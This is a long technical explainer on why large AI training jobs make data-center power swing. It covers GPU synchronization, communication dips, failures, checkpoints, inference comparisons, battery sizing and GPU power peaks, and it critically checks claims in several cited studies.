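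Studies of the power grid often assume lower duty cycles. The load model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* assumes that GPUs compute for 55% to 80% of each training cycle, with every value in that range equally likely. The evidence for this range is thin. In one place, the paper attributes it to two studies of activity on shared GPU clusters, from 2022 and 2024. In another, it cites two different studies, one of a single server's power and one of individual GPU operations. None of the four recorded the power of a very large training job, and the paper acknowledges that measurements from the next generation of data centers aren't public yet.

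In the same model, power falls by 30% on average during synchronization, with a citation to Patel and colleagues. They measured GPU power at 25%, 50% or 80% below TDP at the end of an iteration, so 30% is near the low end of their range.

These two assumptions affect the results in opposite directions. Dips of 30% make the swing smaller than in many real jobs. A duty cycle in the middle of the range makes the swing more disruptive, because a square wave is strongest at its main frequency when it spends equal time at both levels. For a swing of a given height, the formula in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* gives about half the strength at that frequency with a duty cycle of 87% as with one of 70%. A duty cycle of 55% to 80% is plausible for jobs with slow networks or poor overlap, but a well-tuned job could easily have a higher one.

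### Whether communication raises or lowers power

These measurements all show power falling when GPUs synchronize, but *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite. The paper proposes a way for grid operators to notice when several data centers' power demand moves together, using data from SCADA, the system through which they monitor substations. It describes synchronization as drawing "a brief but large power spike" as the GPUs saturate the network, with power falling again as the next compute phase begins.

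Neither of the studies they cite for this, by Choukse and colleagues and by Go and colleagues, supports it. Choukse and colleagues report that power falls during communication, sometimes nearly to idle. Go and colleagues found that setups that relied heavily on tensor parallelism, which spend a lot of time communicating, drew less power. Their measurements showed higher peaks with deep pipelines, which kept the GPUs busier, and with larger micro-batches, which made the work burstier.

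The paper's data can't settle the matter either, because they come from a simulation. Chaudhary and colleagues connected three artificial data centers to a standard model of the New England grid and programmed a step change in power into each communication phase. The paper's timing is also inconsistent. Synchronization supposedly lasts 10 to 30 seconds, yet the simulated jobs run at 0.3 iterations per second, or one every 3.3 seconds.

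The network equipment uses too little power to produce a spike during an all-reduce, even though it works harder then. In Ardestani and colleagues' power budget, the switches that connect the GPUs take about 11 kilowatts for every 72 GPUs. At the planned limit of 960 watts each, those GPUs draw 69 kilowatts. Even if the switches went from zero power during computation to full power during communication, a 16% drop in GPU power would cancel the increase. The smallest drop that Patel and colleagues measured was 25%.

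Power does peak close to the communication phase, which may explain the mix-up. It can rise above its usual level while a GPU computes and communicates at once. It also jumps when the GPUs finish synchronizing and all start computing again, and can exceed TDP for tens of milliseconds. But in both cases the GPUs are computing. The evidence clearly favors a dip in power during exposed communication.

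The mistake probably has little effect on the detection method, which measures how closely the power of different sites moves together and gives the same result whether they all rise or all fall. It would matter more to someone designing a battery to smooth the swings. The battery has to charge while the GPUs communicate and discharge while they compute, and a battery designed with the phases reversed would make the swings larger.

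## Why thousands of GPUs change power at the same moment

Dips in one GPU's power would barely affect a power plant if other GPUs were busy at that moment. In a large training job the others are waiting too, because training is synchronous, meaning no GPU can start an iteration until every GPU has finished the previous one. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a Google DeepMind post about an alternative, says that training a frontier model traditionally requires identical chips to stay in near-perfect synchronization, and that this is highly effective for today's best models.

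### Why the GPUs wait for each other

Data-parallel training relies on all copies of the model staying identical. Every GPU applies the same averaged gradients, so copies that matched before the update still match after it. The result is the same as if a single GPU had processed the whole batch.

Asynchronous training was the usual choice for large jobs when Chen, Pan and colleagues (2016) compared it with synchronous training at Google in *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD*. Central computers called parameter servers held the model. Each worker machine fetched the current parameters, calculated gradients from its own data and sent them back. The servers updated the model immediately, so no worker had to sit idle waiting for the others.

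The drawback is that the model changes while a worker is calculating, so the worker's gradients are based on an outdated copy. Engineers call such gradients stale. Suppose a parameter is at 8, its best value is 0, and two GPUs each calculate that it should fall by 8. Averaging their corrections moves the parameter to 0, but applying them one after the other moves it to 0 and then to −8, as far from the best value as it started.

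Smaller steps prevent the overshoot but slow down training. For a single parameter x whose best value is 0, with step size η and corrections that are τ updates old, each update is

x(t + 1) = x(t) − η · x(t − τ)

This settles at 0 only if η is below 2 sin(π / (4τ + 2)), where τ is the delay in updates. The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one update, and 0.077 with a delay of 20 updates, which is about 4% of the limit with no delay.

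Real models have far more complicated errors, but Chen and colleagues' measurements suggest the same conclusion. In an asynchronous run on 40 machines, gradients were on average 14.5 updates old in the model's top layer and 39 in its bottom layer, which the backward pass reaches last. You'd expect a delay of 39 if each of the other 39 machines updated the model once in the meantime.

They also trained a small model to recognize handwritten digits and deliberately fed it old gradients. Its error rate rose from 0.36% to 0.47% with an average delay of 20 updates and to 0.79% with a delay of 50. Training became unstable when the delay exceeded about 15 updates, so they had to introduce the delay gradually and lower the initial step size. Some runs still failed.

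On a larger image-recognition model, synchronous training reached about half a percentage point higher accuracy than asynchronous training. With 53 machines, it took 3 hours longer, but it finished 6 hours sooner with 106 machines and 18 hours sooner with 212. The benefit of having machines wait for each other grew with the number of machines, and the largest clusters now have hundreds of times as many processors.

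### The slowest GPU sets the pace

In synchronous training, a single late machine (a "straggler") holds up all the others. Chen and colleagues timed 100 machines and found that 98 of them had delivered a given gradient within two seconds in 80% of iterations, but all 100 had done so in only 30%. The longest wait was 310 seconds. They proposed running a few spare machines and discarding the last gradients to arrive. With 100 machines, they estimated that training would finish soonest if the system waited for 96. This shortens the wait, but the machines still start each iteration together.

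Random delays should become a bigger problem as clusters grow. If each GPU has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being late in any iteration, a job on 100 GPUs loses time in 0.1% of its iterations and a job on 100,000 GPUs in 63%.

Real stragglers are less random than that. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, each on at least 128 GPUs. It compared each job's actual duration with its simulated duration if all operations of the same kind had taken equally long. Stragglers had slowed 42.5% of the jobs by at least 10%, and the worst-affected jobs wasted 45% of their computing resources. The slowdown was no greater in larger jobs.

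These delays usually occurred because engineers had divided the model unevenly among pipeline stages, some GPUs had received longer passages of text than others, or a program had paused to free unused memory. Faulty servers caused few of them. Most iterations of an affected job lost a similar amount of time, so stragglers mainly lengthen a dip in power that would have occurred anyway, without making its timing much less regular.

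A straggler also lowers the power draw of healthy GPUs. Ardestani and colleagues report that when a power limit slows one GPU, the others finish their work and draw less power while they wait for it. Meta's control software therefore tries to spread any necessary power reduction evenly across all the GPUs in a job.

The wait keeps the GPUs aligned for as long as the job runs. In the worked example, an iteration lasts 3.4 seconds. If one GPU were 1% faster than another and didn't have to wait, it would gain 0.034 seconds per iteration. After 50 iterations, or less than three minutes, it would be half a cycle ahead, and its power would dip while the slower GPU was computing. In synchronous training, the faster GPU loses its lead at the end of every iteration because it waits for the slower one.

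### Adding up 50,000 GPUs

How much this alignment matters depends on how variations add up. Take 50,000 H100s that each draw 700 watts for 80% of the time and 140 watts for the rest, the two levels in Jensen and colleagues' example. The average per GPU is

0.8 × 700 + 0.2 × 140 = 588 watts

which makes 29.4 megawatts in total, whether or not the GPUs are synchronized.

The standard deviation, σ, measures how far power typically is from this average. Each GPU is 112 watts above the average for 80% of the time and 448 watts below it for 20%:

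σ = √(0.8 × 112² + 0.2 × 448²) = 224 watts

If the GPUs are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. The total variance is N · σ² for N GPUs, so the standard deviation is

√N · σ = √50,000 × 224 watts ≈ 0.05 megawatts

Total power would stay within 0.15 megawatts of its average, or about half a percent, nearly all the time, because some GPUs would resume while others paused.

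If the GPUs are perfectly synchronized, the total is simply N times the power of one GPU. It switches between 35 and 7 megawatts, and its standard deviation is

N · σ = 50,000 × 224 watts = 11.2 megawatts

When the GPUs are synchronized, their total power varies √N times as much as when they are independent, or about 224 times. (The standard deviation of one GPU's power also happens to be 224 watts.) A cluster 100 times as large would have 100 times the synchronized variation but only 10 times the random variation, so the random variation would be a smaller share of its total power.

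GPUs synchronize only within a job, so a site that runs several jobs falls between these extremes. If k equal jobs run independently, the standard deviation of the site's total power is N · σ / √k.

| How the 50,000 GPUs are divided | Average power | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Every GPU independent | 29.4 MW | 0.05 MW |
| 100 jobs of 500 GPUs | 29.4 MW | 1.1 MW |
| 8 jobs of 6,250 GPUs | 29.4 MW | 4.0 MW |
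| One job | 29.4 MW | 11.2 MW |

*Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) compares several training jobs with cycles of about a second each. When the cycles were closely aligned, total power had a standard deviation of 0.93 megawatts. Random delays between the jobs' starting times reduced it to 0.55, and carefully chosen delays reduced it to 0.49. If two jobs both repeat once a second, delaying one by half a second can make its peaks coincide with the other's dips.

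The largest sites get little of this benefit. Gan and Ranganathan write that no more than a few large jobs now dominate the power use of an entire Google cluster. Ardestani and colleagues attribute swings across a data center to cases where most of its GPUs work on one job.

Meta's experience with Llama 3 offers a rough check on the calculation. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) quotes Meta's paper on the model, which reports fluctuations "on the order of tens of megawatts" when tens of thousands of GPUs change power together. The 2025 paper puts the cluster at 24,000 H100s. With the power levels above, the total power of that many GPUs would have a standard deviation of about 0.03 megawatts if they were independent and would swing by 13 megawatts if they were synchronized. Meta's figure is hundreds of times too large for independent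 GPUs, but it can't confirm the 13 megawatts exactly because it also covers the start and end of jobs and equipment other than GPUs.

### How exact the synchronization is

Ardestani and colleagues found that even in synchronous training, the power peaks of different GPUs and racks occur milliseconds apart. Meta therefore reserves somewhat less power per rack than it would need if all the peaks coincided.

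Timing differences of a few milliseconds between racks reduce brief changes in total power but not long ones. Suppose the racks in a cluster restart at times spread evenly over 10 milliseconds. If each rack's power spikes for one millisecond, at most a tenth of the racks spike at once, so the spike in total power is a tenth as high as it would be with perfect timing. If each rack's power dips for a full second, all the racks are in the dip together for 990 milliseconds, so total power falls as far as it would with perfect timing but drops and recovers more gradually.

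The power dips at the end of each iteration typically last from a tenth of a second to a few seconds, so the divergence that Meta found barely affects them. It also barely changes how steeply power rises and falls at the grid connection, because the power supplies already stretch any change to about 50 milliseconds. Pipelines spread the GPUs' pauses over longer periods, but they do so by design and in every iteration.

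*A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) includes a power curve from a server with eight H100 GPUs, measured 50 times a second. The server's power stayed above idle during the dips because some communication continued in the background. If waiting GPUs drew 350 watts instead of 140, the swing would shrink from 28 megawatts to 17.5, but it would still be over 200 times as large as the random variation the same GPUs would produce if they ran independently.

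### Cloud computing and inference

At an industry conference in 2025, Google compared power fluctuations from cloud computing and AI work. Power fluctuated by about 1.5 megawatts in a cloud data center and about 15 megawatts in an AI data center. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who reproduce the comparison, describe this as roughly a 15-fold difference, but the two figures differ by a factor of 10.

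Either way, the gap is much smaller than the factor of 224 in the calculation. One likely reason is that cloud servers aren't fully independent. They share busy hours, for example, and a popular service can keep thousands of them busy at once. A weak connection is enough to make a large difference. If the power of any two GPUs has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of a large group is approximately

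N · σ · √ρ

With a correlation of 1% between the GPUs' power draws, their total power would vary a tenth as much as if they were fully synchronized. For the 50,000 GPUs, that would be 1.1 megawatts, more than 20 times the variation if they were independent.

Inference is a closer comparison because it uses the same chips. An inference server first reads the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill, which is limited by how fast the chip can compute. It then writes the answer one token at a time, a stage called decode, which is limited by memory bandwidth. Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026), in *From Servers to Sites*, put the GPU's power at 80% to 90% of its thermal design power (TDP) during prefill and 40% to 60% during decode. Between requests, the GPU's power falls toward its idle level.

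Researchers measured the power of servers with eight A100s or H100s, then used the results to simulate a day at a site with 240 inference servers, based on real traffic from Microsoft's cloud. The standard deviation of power was 58% of the average for a single server, but under 13% for the whole site. In the training example, it is 38% for a single GPU and also 38% for the entire synchronized cluster. The inference site's power is therefore much steadier than the training cluster's, relative to the average, even though each inference server varies more than a training GPU.

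If the 240 servers had been completely independent, averaging would have reduced the variation to about 4%. The variation beyond that probably comes mostly from the daily rise and fall in traffic. This change was slow, with power shifting by at most 0.11 megawatts between 15-minute periods at a site that peaked at 0.75 megawatts. Wilkins and colleagues caution that requests in real systems can be more strongly correlated than in their simulation, which would make the site's power less steady.

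These results support Uptime Institute's July 2026 statement that inference doesn't create electrical patterns like those of training. Power demand from inference can still vary, however. According to *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026), short-term changes in the number of requests affect power demand much more directly than changes in the amount of scheduled work. The effect is weaker at busy sites, where GPUs have little room to draw more power, and when requests take long to finish.

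Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much synchronization would make inference difficult for the grid in *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak*. They recorded the power use of an RTX 4090 desktop GPU as it answered requests with a small model, then combined the recordings into simulated fleets of 10,000 servers. For each fleet, they calculated how quickly reserve generation would have to respond to keep up with changes in demand.

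| Share of servers that change power together | Required speed of response, compared with independent servers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2 times |
| 5% | 8 times |
| 20% | 32 times |
| 100% | About 158 times |

The √N rule predicts a factor of 100 for full synchronization. The simulated factor is higher, probably because the fastest changes on a single server are rare, large jumps. These jumps mostly average out across independent servers but happen at the same time when the servers are synchronized.

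An error in the first version of the study shows how easily a small shared pattern can dominate the total. Each recording began with about five seconds in which the GPU's power climbed from 300 to 410 watts. Because the simulated servers all drew on the same part of their recordings, these climbs added up to as much as 2.9 megawatts per minute across the fleet, while the total requirement for independent servers was only about 2 to 4 megawatts per minute. Li and colleagues removed the first eight seconds of each recording in the corrected version.

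Many servers at real inference sites can also change power at once. Li and colleagues give the examples of sudden traffic surges, requests redirected from a failed site to another, and batch jobs that start at the same time, though none of these appeared in their recordings. Such events don't normally repeat every few seconds for weeks, as training iterations do.

The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less clear. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect large inference systems to behave more like training as companies spread each model over many servers, which have to wait for data from each other. They mention reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces answers and learns from the scores they receive. Producing the answers is inference, but the GPUs then use them to update the model. In a simple version, the update can't begin until the longest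 answer is complete, so GPUs with shorter answers run out of work one by one, and then all the GPUs start the update together.

That would make power fall gradually and rise abruptly, with a longer cycle than in ordinary training. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues predict that inference will also cause problems, though smaller ones than training. They base this on how the systems work, not on measurements from such a site. The prediction is plausible for reinforcement learning in particular, but whether it holds depends on how companies run the training, because they can use some GPUs to generate new answers while others update the model.

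### Training with looser synchronization

Because the wait aligns the GPUs, removing it would also remove most of the swing. Researchers have tried several compromises between waiting for everyone and not waiting at all. *Communication-Efficient Distributed Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, describes one from Ho and colleagues in which fast machines may run ahead of slow ones, but only by a fixed number of iterations. In another, designed to prevent network congestion, machines take turns sending their updates at evenly spaced times, which would also spread out the dips in power.

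These methods have had little influence on how companies train large language models. Lin and colleagues report that asynchronous training and methods that drop late updates are not widely used because of concerns about accuracy. Spare machines are also expensive when one copy of a model takes up dozens or hundreds of GPUs.

The most developed recent alternative is Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo. Its predecessor, DiLoCo, divides a cluster into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps. The learners then compare their parameters with the last shared version and combine the changes. This greatly reduces the data they exchange, but they still have to wait for each other whenever they combine changes.

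*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) explains how the new version avoids the wait. It divides the model's parameters into 24 pieces. At each step, the learners send their versions of one piece to a central program and continue training. The program combines the versions it has received, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data. The result reaches the learners about two steps later. If a learner is slow or has failed, the others continue without it.

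How long the central program waits before combining the pieces matters a great deal. The team tested this on a model with 2 billion parameters, using eight learners on two generations of Google's AI chips so that some were substantially slower than others.

| When the program combines the pieces | Share of time spent on useful training | Average score on text tests | Average score on image tests |
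|---|---|---|---|
| When all eight learners have reported | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| As soon as one learner has reported | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| After one has reported and a short grace period has passed | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Combining the pieces immediately kept the chips busy but produced a clearly worse model. Adding a grace period recovered nearly all of the lost quality without losing time, because the learners kept training during it. In larger tests, models with up to 9 billion parameters did about as well as synchronously trained ones. Douillard reports average scores of 64.1% for the new method and 64.4% for the conventional one. In simulations with 1.2 million chips and frequent failures, chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that could continue without the failed chips.

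So the loss in quality that Chen and colleagues measured is not inevitable. But Decoupled DiLoCo would reduce power swings less than its name suggests, because the chips within each learner still train synchronously. A 50,000-GPU cluster with eight learners matches the eight-job row in the earlier table. The standard deviation of its power would fall from 11.2 to 4.0 megawatts, which is still about 80 times what it would be if every GPU ran independently. If the learners' cycles drifted at random, all eight would still dip together for about a fifth of a second per day in total, and the cluster's power would then drop by the full 28 megawatts. Using more learners would reduce the swings further, but each learner needs enough GPUs to hold a copy of the model.

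The method reduces power swings most when the learners are in different places, since each site then has a smaller swing. Google has done this on a moderate scale. Douillard reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. Llama 3.1 has over 30 times as many parameters. The paper's experiments used thousands of real chips, and larger numbers were simulated.

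## Larger and less regular swings from starts, checkpoints and failures

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts. According to the passage that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues quote, these swings occur, for example, when all the GPUs wait for a checkpoint or for communication, or when the whole job starts or shuts down.

The regular dip in each iteration is probably too small to explain swings of that size. The training job used about 16,000 of the cluster's 24,000 H100s, so if each GPU's power falls by 560 watts during communication, the job's power falls by 9 megawatts. The start or end of the job could cause a swing closer to Meta's figure. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the power of the whole cluster's computing equipment at 30 megawatts, so the job, which used two-thirds of the GPUs, could draw about 20 megawatts.

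### How a job starts and ends

Before a job starts, its GPUs are idle, and each H100 draws about 70 watts. Each server then loads the training program, and the GPUs connect to each other and receive their parts of the model. These steps take little arithmetic, so power stays fairly low until the first iteration, when all the GPUs start computing together. For 100,000 H100s, the increase is about 63 megawatts.

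In *The Unseen AI Disruptions for Power Grids*, Li, Mughees and colleagues (2024) recorded the power draw of one AMD desktop GPU over a whole job, fine-tuning a small language model for a little under an hour. After an initial spike, power stayed low for most of the first 350 seconds. It then varied mostly between 250 and 330 watts, with regular drops to near zero that coincided with pauses to evaluate the model. It fell sharply at the end.

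A large job can end just as abruptly. When Jensen and colleagues replayed the last few minutes of a training run to test their equipment, power dropped steeply as the job finished. How long power then stays low depends on whether the operator has another job ready. At a site with many small jobs, some start as others end, but a site running a single large job has no other jobs to offset the drop. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* treats the turnover of jobs as a source of variation separate from the swings within each job.

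A run that lasts months has only one planned start and one planned end, but every failure adds an unplanned stop and restart.

### Why one failed GPU idles the rest

If one GPU out of 100,000 fails during the backward pass, the other 99,999 finish their calculations and begin the all-reduce, which can't finish without the missing gradients. Within seconds they are all waiting, and each one's power has fallen from 700 watts to about 140. This cuts the cluster's power by about 56 megawatts.

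At first, a failure can look like a stalled transfer. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that network problems on the largest clusters sometimes leave GPUs idle for up to a few seconds during an all-reduce. If the late data arrives, the GPUs resume and power jumps back up. If it never arrives, the software waits until it reaches a time limit. In PyTorch, a widely used set of tools for training, the default limit is ten minutes, though operators can shorten it.

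When the program ends, power falls a second time, from the waiting level to idle. If the faulty part produces an error message, the software can stop the job immediately, so power drops straight to idle. Li, Mughees and colleagues write that an unplanned stop at a megawatt-scale site can cut its power within a few seconds or less.

The remaining GPUs usually can't continue without the failed one, because it held part of the model or processed part of the batch. The operator's software replaces the faulty server with a spare, restarts the program and loads the last checkpoint. The GPUs then repeat any iterations completed since that checkpoint, and power returns to its full level as soon as they start computing.

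### How often large jobs fail

Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training on up to 16,384 H100s. It had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance and changes to the job. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. Problems with the GPUs and their memory caused more than half of the unexpected interruptions.

The job still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, so each interruption took up less than 17 minutes on average, including the time spent repeating lost work. Power was low for only part of that time.

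These figures make it possible to estimate the failure rate for other cluster sizes. With 16,384 GPUs and 3.1 hours between failures, there was one failure for every 50,700 hours of GPU operation, or 5.8 years. This includes failures of cables, switches and software as well as GPUs. If failures are independent and their rate per GPU stays the same, the expected time between them for N GPUs is

T = 50,700 hours / N

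| GPUs in the job | Expected time between unexpected interruptions |
|---|---|
| 8 | About 9 months |
| 1,000 | 2.1 days |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes |

A single server might run for most of a year before failing, while a 100,000-GPU job would have about 48 failures a day.

Later in 2024, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues at Meta published somewhat higher failure rates in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*. They used failures on A100 clusters to project an average of 1.8 hours between failures for a job on 16,384 GPUs and about 14 minutes for one on 131,072. At the Llama 3 rate, the larger job would average 23 minutes between failures. Neither estimate covers the newer Blackwell racks, which may have higher or lower failure rates.

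If failures occur at random and average one every 30 minutes, there is a 15% chance that the next one comes within five minutes and a 14% chance that it takes more than an hour. A grid operator can learn the rhythm of a job's iterations by watching its power for a minute or two, but can't predict when the next GPU will fail, even by watching for longer.

### Checkpoints

Operators save checkpoints to limit how much work is lost in a failure. A checkpoint contains the model's parameters and the running averages that the training method needs. It commonly takes 14 bytes per parameter, so a checkpoint of the largest Llama 3 model would take up about 5.7 terabytes, or 350 megabytes for each of 16,384 GPUs. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta figures showing that the actual amount varied between 1 megabyte and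 4 gigabytes per GPU.

In a simple checkpointing system, all the GPUs stop between iterations so that they save the same version of the model. Each GPU writes its part to storage, and training resumes when the last one finishes. Choukse and colleagues explain that the GPUs' computing circuits are idle or nearly idle during the save, as they are during an all-reduce, so power falls about as far as in a regular dip.

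Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say this lasts a few milliseconds, while Uptime Institute reports that power shoots back up tens of seconds later. Both may be right, because the length of the pause depends on where the data has to go before the GPUs can continue. Copying 350 megabytes to the server's ordinary memory takes about 7 milliseconds at 50 gigabytes per second, and the server can send it on to storage while training continues. If the GPUs have to wait for the storage system, the pause is much longer. Meta's storage system could sustain 2 terabytes per second, so 5.7 terabytes would take about 3 seconds, and a system a tenth as fast would take almost half a minute.

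Only the longer pauses matter to a power plant, since the servers' power supplies smooth out changes of a few milliseconds.

The best interval between checkpoints depends on the failure rate. If each checkpoint pauses training for c seconds and the operator saves one every T seconds, the pauses take up a share c/T of the time. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, so with M seconds between failures, the share lost to repeated work is T/(2M). The total loss is smallest when

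T = √(2 · c · M)

For a 30-second pause and the Llama 3 failure rate, this gives a checkpoint about every 14 minutes with 16,384 GPUs and every 5.5 minutes with 100,000. Larger jobs therefore fail more often and also need more frequent checkpoints. These intervals are consistent with Jensen and colleagues' statement that checkpoints, restarts, faults and stalls together cause swings every few minutes. Operators want shorter pauses because, with 100,000 GPUs, pauses and repeated work would take up 18% of the time if each checkpoint took 30 seconds, but about 3% if it took one second.

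Checkpoints should be easier to predict than failures because the operator schedules them, but the power dips they cause can vary even on the same cluster. *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (2026) represents the dips as a set of scenarios, each with its own probability and curve for how power falls and recovers. Liu and colleagues propose that data centers warn grid operators of the periods when a checkpoint may occur, though their method still treats the exact time as uncertain.

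### The trace with dips every 22 seconds

Jensen and colleagues took their test trace from Choukse and colleagues' recording of a production job. The largest dips in the trace are about 22 seconds apart, and neither paper explains what causes them.

They are probably not checkpoints. By the formula above, saving one every 22 seconds would make sense for a 100,000-GPU job only if each pause lasted about 0.13 seconds, and a smaller job would need even shorter pauses. The pattern also repeats almost identically each time, which suggests a single long iteration with shorter dips inside it. That would fit the faster fluctuations Choukse and colleagues found in the same job. So the trace is better evidence of the regular rhythm than of checkpoints or failures.

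### Whether clusters lose 80% to 95% of their load

Jensen and colleagues also state that large clusters "may shed 80-95% of their load in fractions of a second". They cite four sources:

- NVIDIA describes abrupt transitions between idle and high power but gives no percentage.
- Choukse and colleagues describe GPUs going from close to their thermal design power to close to idle, also without a percentage.
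- Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that training loads go from full to "nearly idle" in fractions of a second.
- Li, Mughees and colleagues measured drops of about 320 watts on an RTX 4090 desktop card whose power peaked at 461 watts, a fall of about 70%.

The range therefore looks like Jensen and colleagues' own estimate of what "nearly idle" means. It is reasonable for a single GPU. An H100's power falls by 80% if it drops from 700 watts to 140, and by 90% if it drops to its measured idle level of 72.5 watts. A 95% drop would require an idle level of 35 watts, about half the measured level.

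A whole site's power demand falls by a smaller percentage than its GPUs' demand unless its other equipment powers down too. GPUs draw about two thirds of the power at Meta's GB200 cluster, so if their demand fell by 90% and nothing else changed, the site's demand would fall by about 60%.

There is evidence that a whole site's power demand can fall further, but not that quickly. RenewEconomy, an Australian news site, cites NERC as reporting that AI training loads dropped by about 90%, from more than 400 megawatts to 40, and recovered within minutes. The timing suggests that a job stopped and restarted. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* also cites variations between 10% and 100% of a site's rated load.

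NERC also provides the best measurement of speed, which Liu and colleagues cite. In a 50-megawatt section of a 200-megawatt training site, NERC recorded power changing at up to 1.9 times the rated level per second for about a quarter of a second. If the rated level is that of the section, its power changed by 24 megawatts, or nearly half. (Using the whole site's rating would give 95 megawatts, more than the section can draw.) There is therefore good evidence for a loss of half the load in a fraction of a second, and for a loss of 90% over minutes. Jensen and colleagues describe a 90% loss in a fraction of a second, which is plausible for racks of GPUs but goes beyond these measurements for a whole site.

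### The energy needed to cover each event

The Llama 3 period had only 466 interruptions, compared with about 1.4 million regular dips if each iteration took 3.4 seconds, as in the earlier worked example. But a battery that has to keep these events from affecting the grid must be large enough for the longest one, however rare it is.

When a GPU's power drops and the supply stays constant, the battery has to absorb energy equal to the drop in watts multiplied by its length in seconds. For a regular dip of 560 watts lasting 0.4 seconds, that is 224 joules per GPU. For a 30-second checkpoint with the same drop in power, it is 75 times as much.

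After a failure or the end of a job, the battery has to absorb the surplus power only until generators reduce their output. According to Jensen and colleagues, a fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 megawatts per minute. At 15 megawatts per minute, one turbine would need about four minutes to match a 63-megawatt drop in demand. The surplus shrinks steadily over that time, so the battery absorbs half as much energy as it would if the surplus stayed at 63 megawatts. On a large grid, many generators share the adjustment, so the battery could be smaller.

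| Event, for 100,000 H100s | Power per GPU falls from 700 W to | Time to cover | How often | Energy per GPU | Energy for the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dip | 140 W | 0.4 s | Every 3.4 s | 0.22 kJ | 6 kWh |
| Stalled communication | 140 W | 3 s | No published rate | 1.7 kJ | 47 kWh |
| Checkpoint with a long pause | 140 W | 30 s | About every 5.5 min | 17 kJ | 470 kWh |
| Failure | 72.5 W | About 4 min | About every 30 min, at random | 79 kJ | 2,200 kWh |
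| End of job | 72.5 W | About 4 min | Once per run | 79 kJ | 2,200 kWh |

A start or restart draws about as much energy out of the battery, which has to supply the GPUs while the turbine catches up.

The power supplies in NVIDIA's GB300 racks store 65 joules per GPU, enough to cover a 560-watt drop for a little over a tenth of a second. Covering the failure in the example would take about 1,200 times as much storage. Choukse and colleagues conclude that storage large enough for starts and stops would be expensive, would take up a lot of rack space, and may not be worth it for events this rare. They prefer to have the GPUs raise and lower their power gradually.

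## How demand can exceed the level a site was designed for

The swings described so far are drops from full power, but Drew Baglino's figure in Malik's article is for a 1-gigawatt site that briefly uses 1.5 gigawatts. Demand can exceed the planned level either because GPUs draw more than their rated power for some milliseconds or because planners usually reserve less power than a site's equipment could theoretically draw. There is good evidence for both, but neither makes it likely that a whole site takes 50% more from the grid than its connection can supply.

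### Why a GPU can draw more than its rated power

Because TDP is a limit on average power, a GPU that has just been waiting for data can exceed it for about 50 milliseconds. Engineers call these bursts electrical design peaks, or EDP peaks. Choukse and colleagues tested GB200s and saw a peak each time the workload increased.

The energy involved is small. Suppose a GPU with a TDP of 1,000 watts draws 1.5 times that for 50 milliseconds. The extra energy is

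(1,500 − 1,000) watts × 0.05 seconds = 25 joules

While the same GPU waits at 200 watts, it uses 800 watts less than its TDP allows. It makes up for the peak in

25 joules / 800 watts ≈ 31 milliseconds

This example illustrates what a limit on average power permits, not the rule that a GPU's controller follows. The pause at the end of a training iteration is usually much longer than 31 milliseconds. A pause of 0.4 seconds, as in the earlier worked example, would save 320 joules, enough for 0.64 seconds at 1,500 watts. A limit on average power alone would therefore allow much longer peaks than GPUs produce. The GPU's clock controller and the electrical limits of the parts that supply its power have to end the peaks sooner.

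The controller also causes many of the peaks, according to *PACER* (Jain, Morris and colleagues, 2026), a study from AMD and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. On AMD's MI300X GPU, the controller raises the clock speed and voltage when power is below the limit and lowers them when power is above it. It makes these adjustments every one or two milliseconds, on the assumption that the work won't change much in between. But many operations in AI models last only a few hundred microseconds. If a memory-bound operation comes just before a large matrix multiplication, the controller raises the clock speed during the memory-bound operation, and the multiplication starts at a speed that can't be sustained within the TDP. When voltage rises in proportion to clock speed, a clock that is 10% too fast raises dynamic power by a third. The controller then detects the excess and slows the clock again.

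The same thing can happen at the end of a single matrix multiplication. The MI300X has 304 compute units, which process a large multiplication in rounds. One multiplication in the study took 23.5 rounds, so about half the units were idle in the last round. When power dips like this, the controller raises the clock speed just before the next batch of work arrives.

Jain and colleagues measured power every millisecond while the GPU, which has a TDP of 750 watts, ran several language models and an image generator. About 80% of the peaks were between 1 and 1.2 times TDP. The highest reached 1.7 times TDP, but peaks that high occurred less than 1% of the time. Most tests used models that were already trained, but fine-tuning a Llama 2 model produced a very similar distribution. Each reading is an average, so any spikes shorter than a millisecond would look lower than they were.

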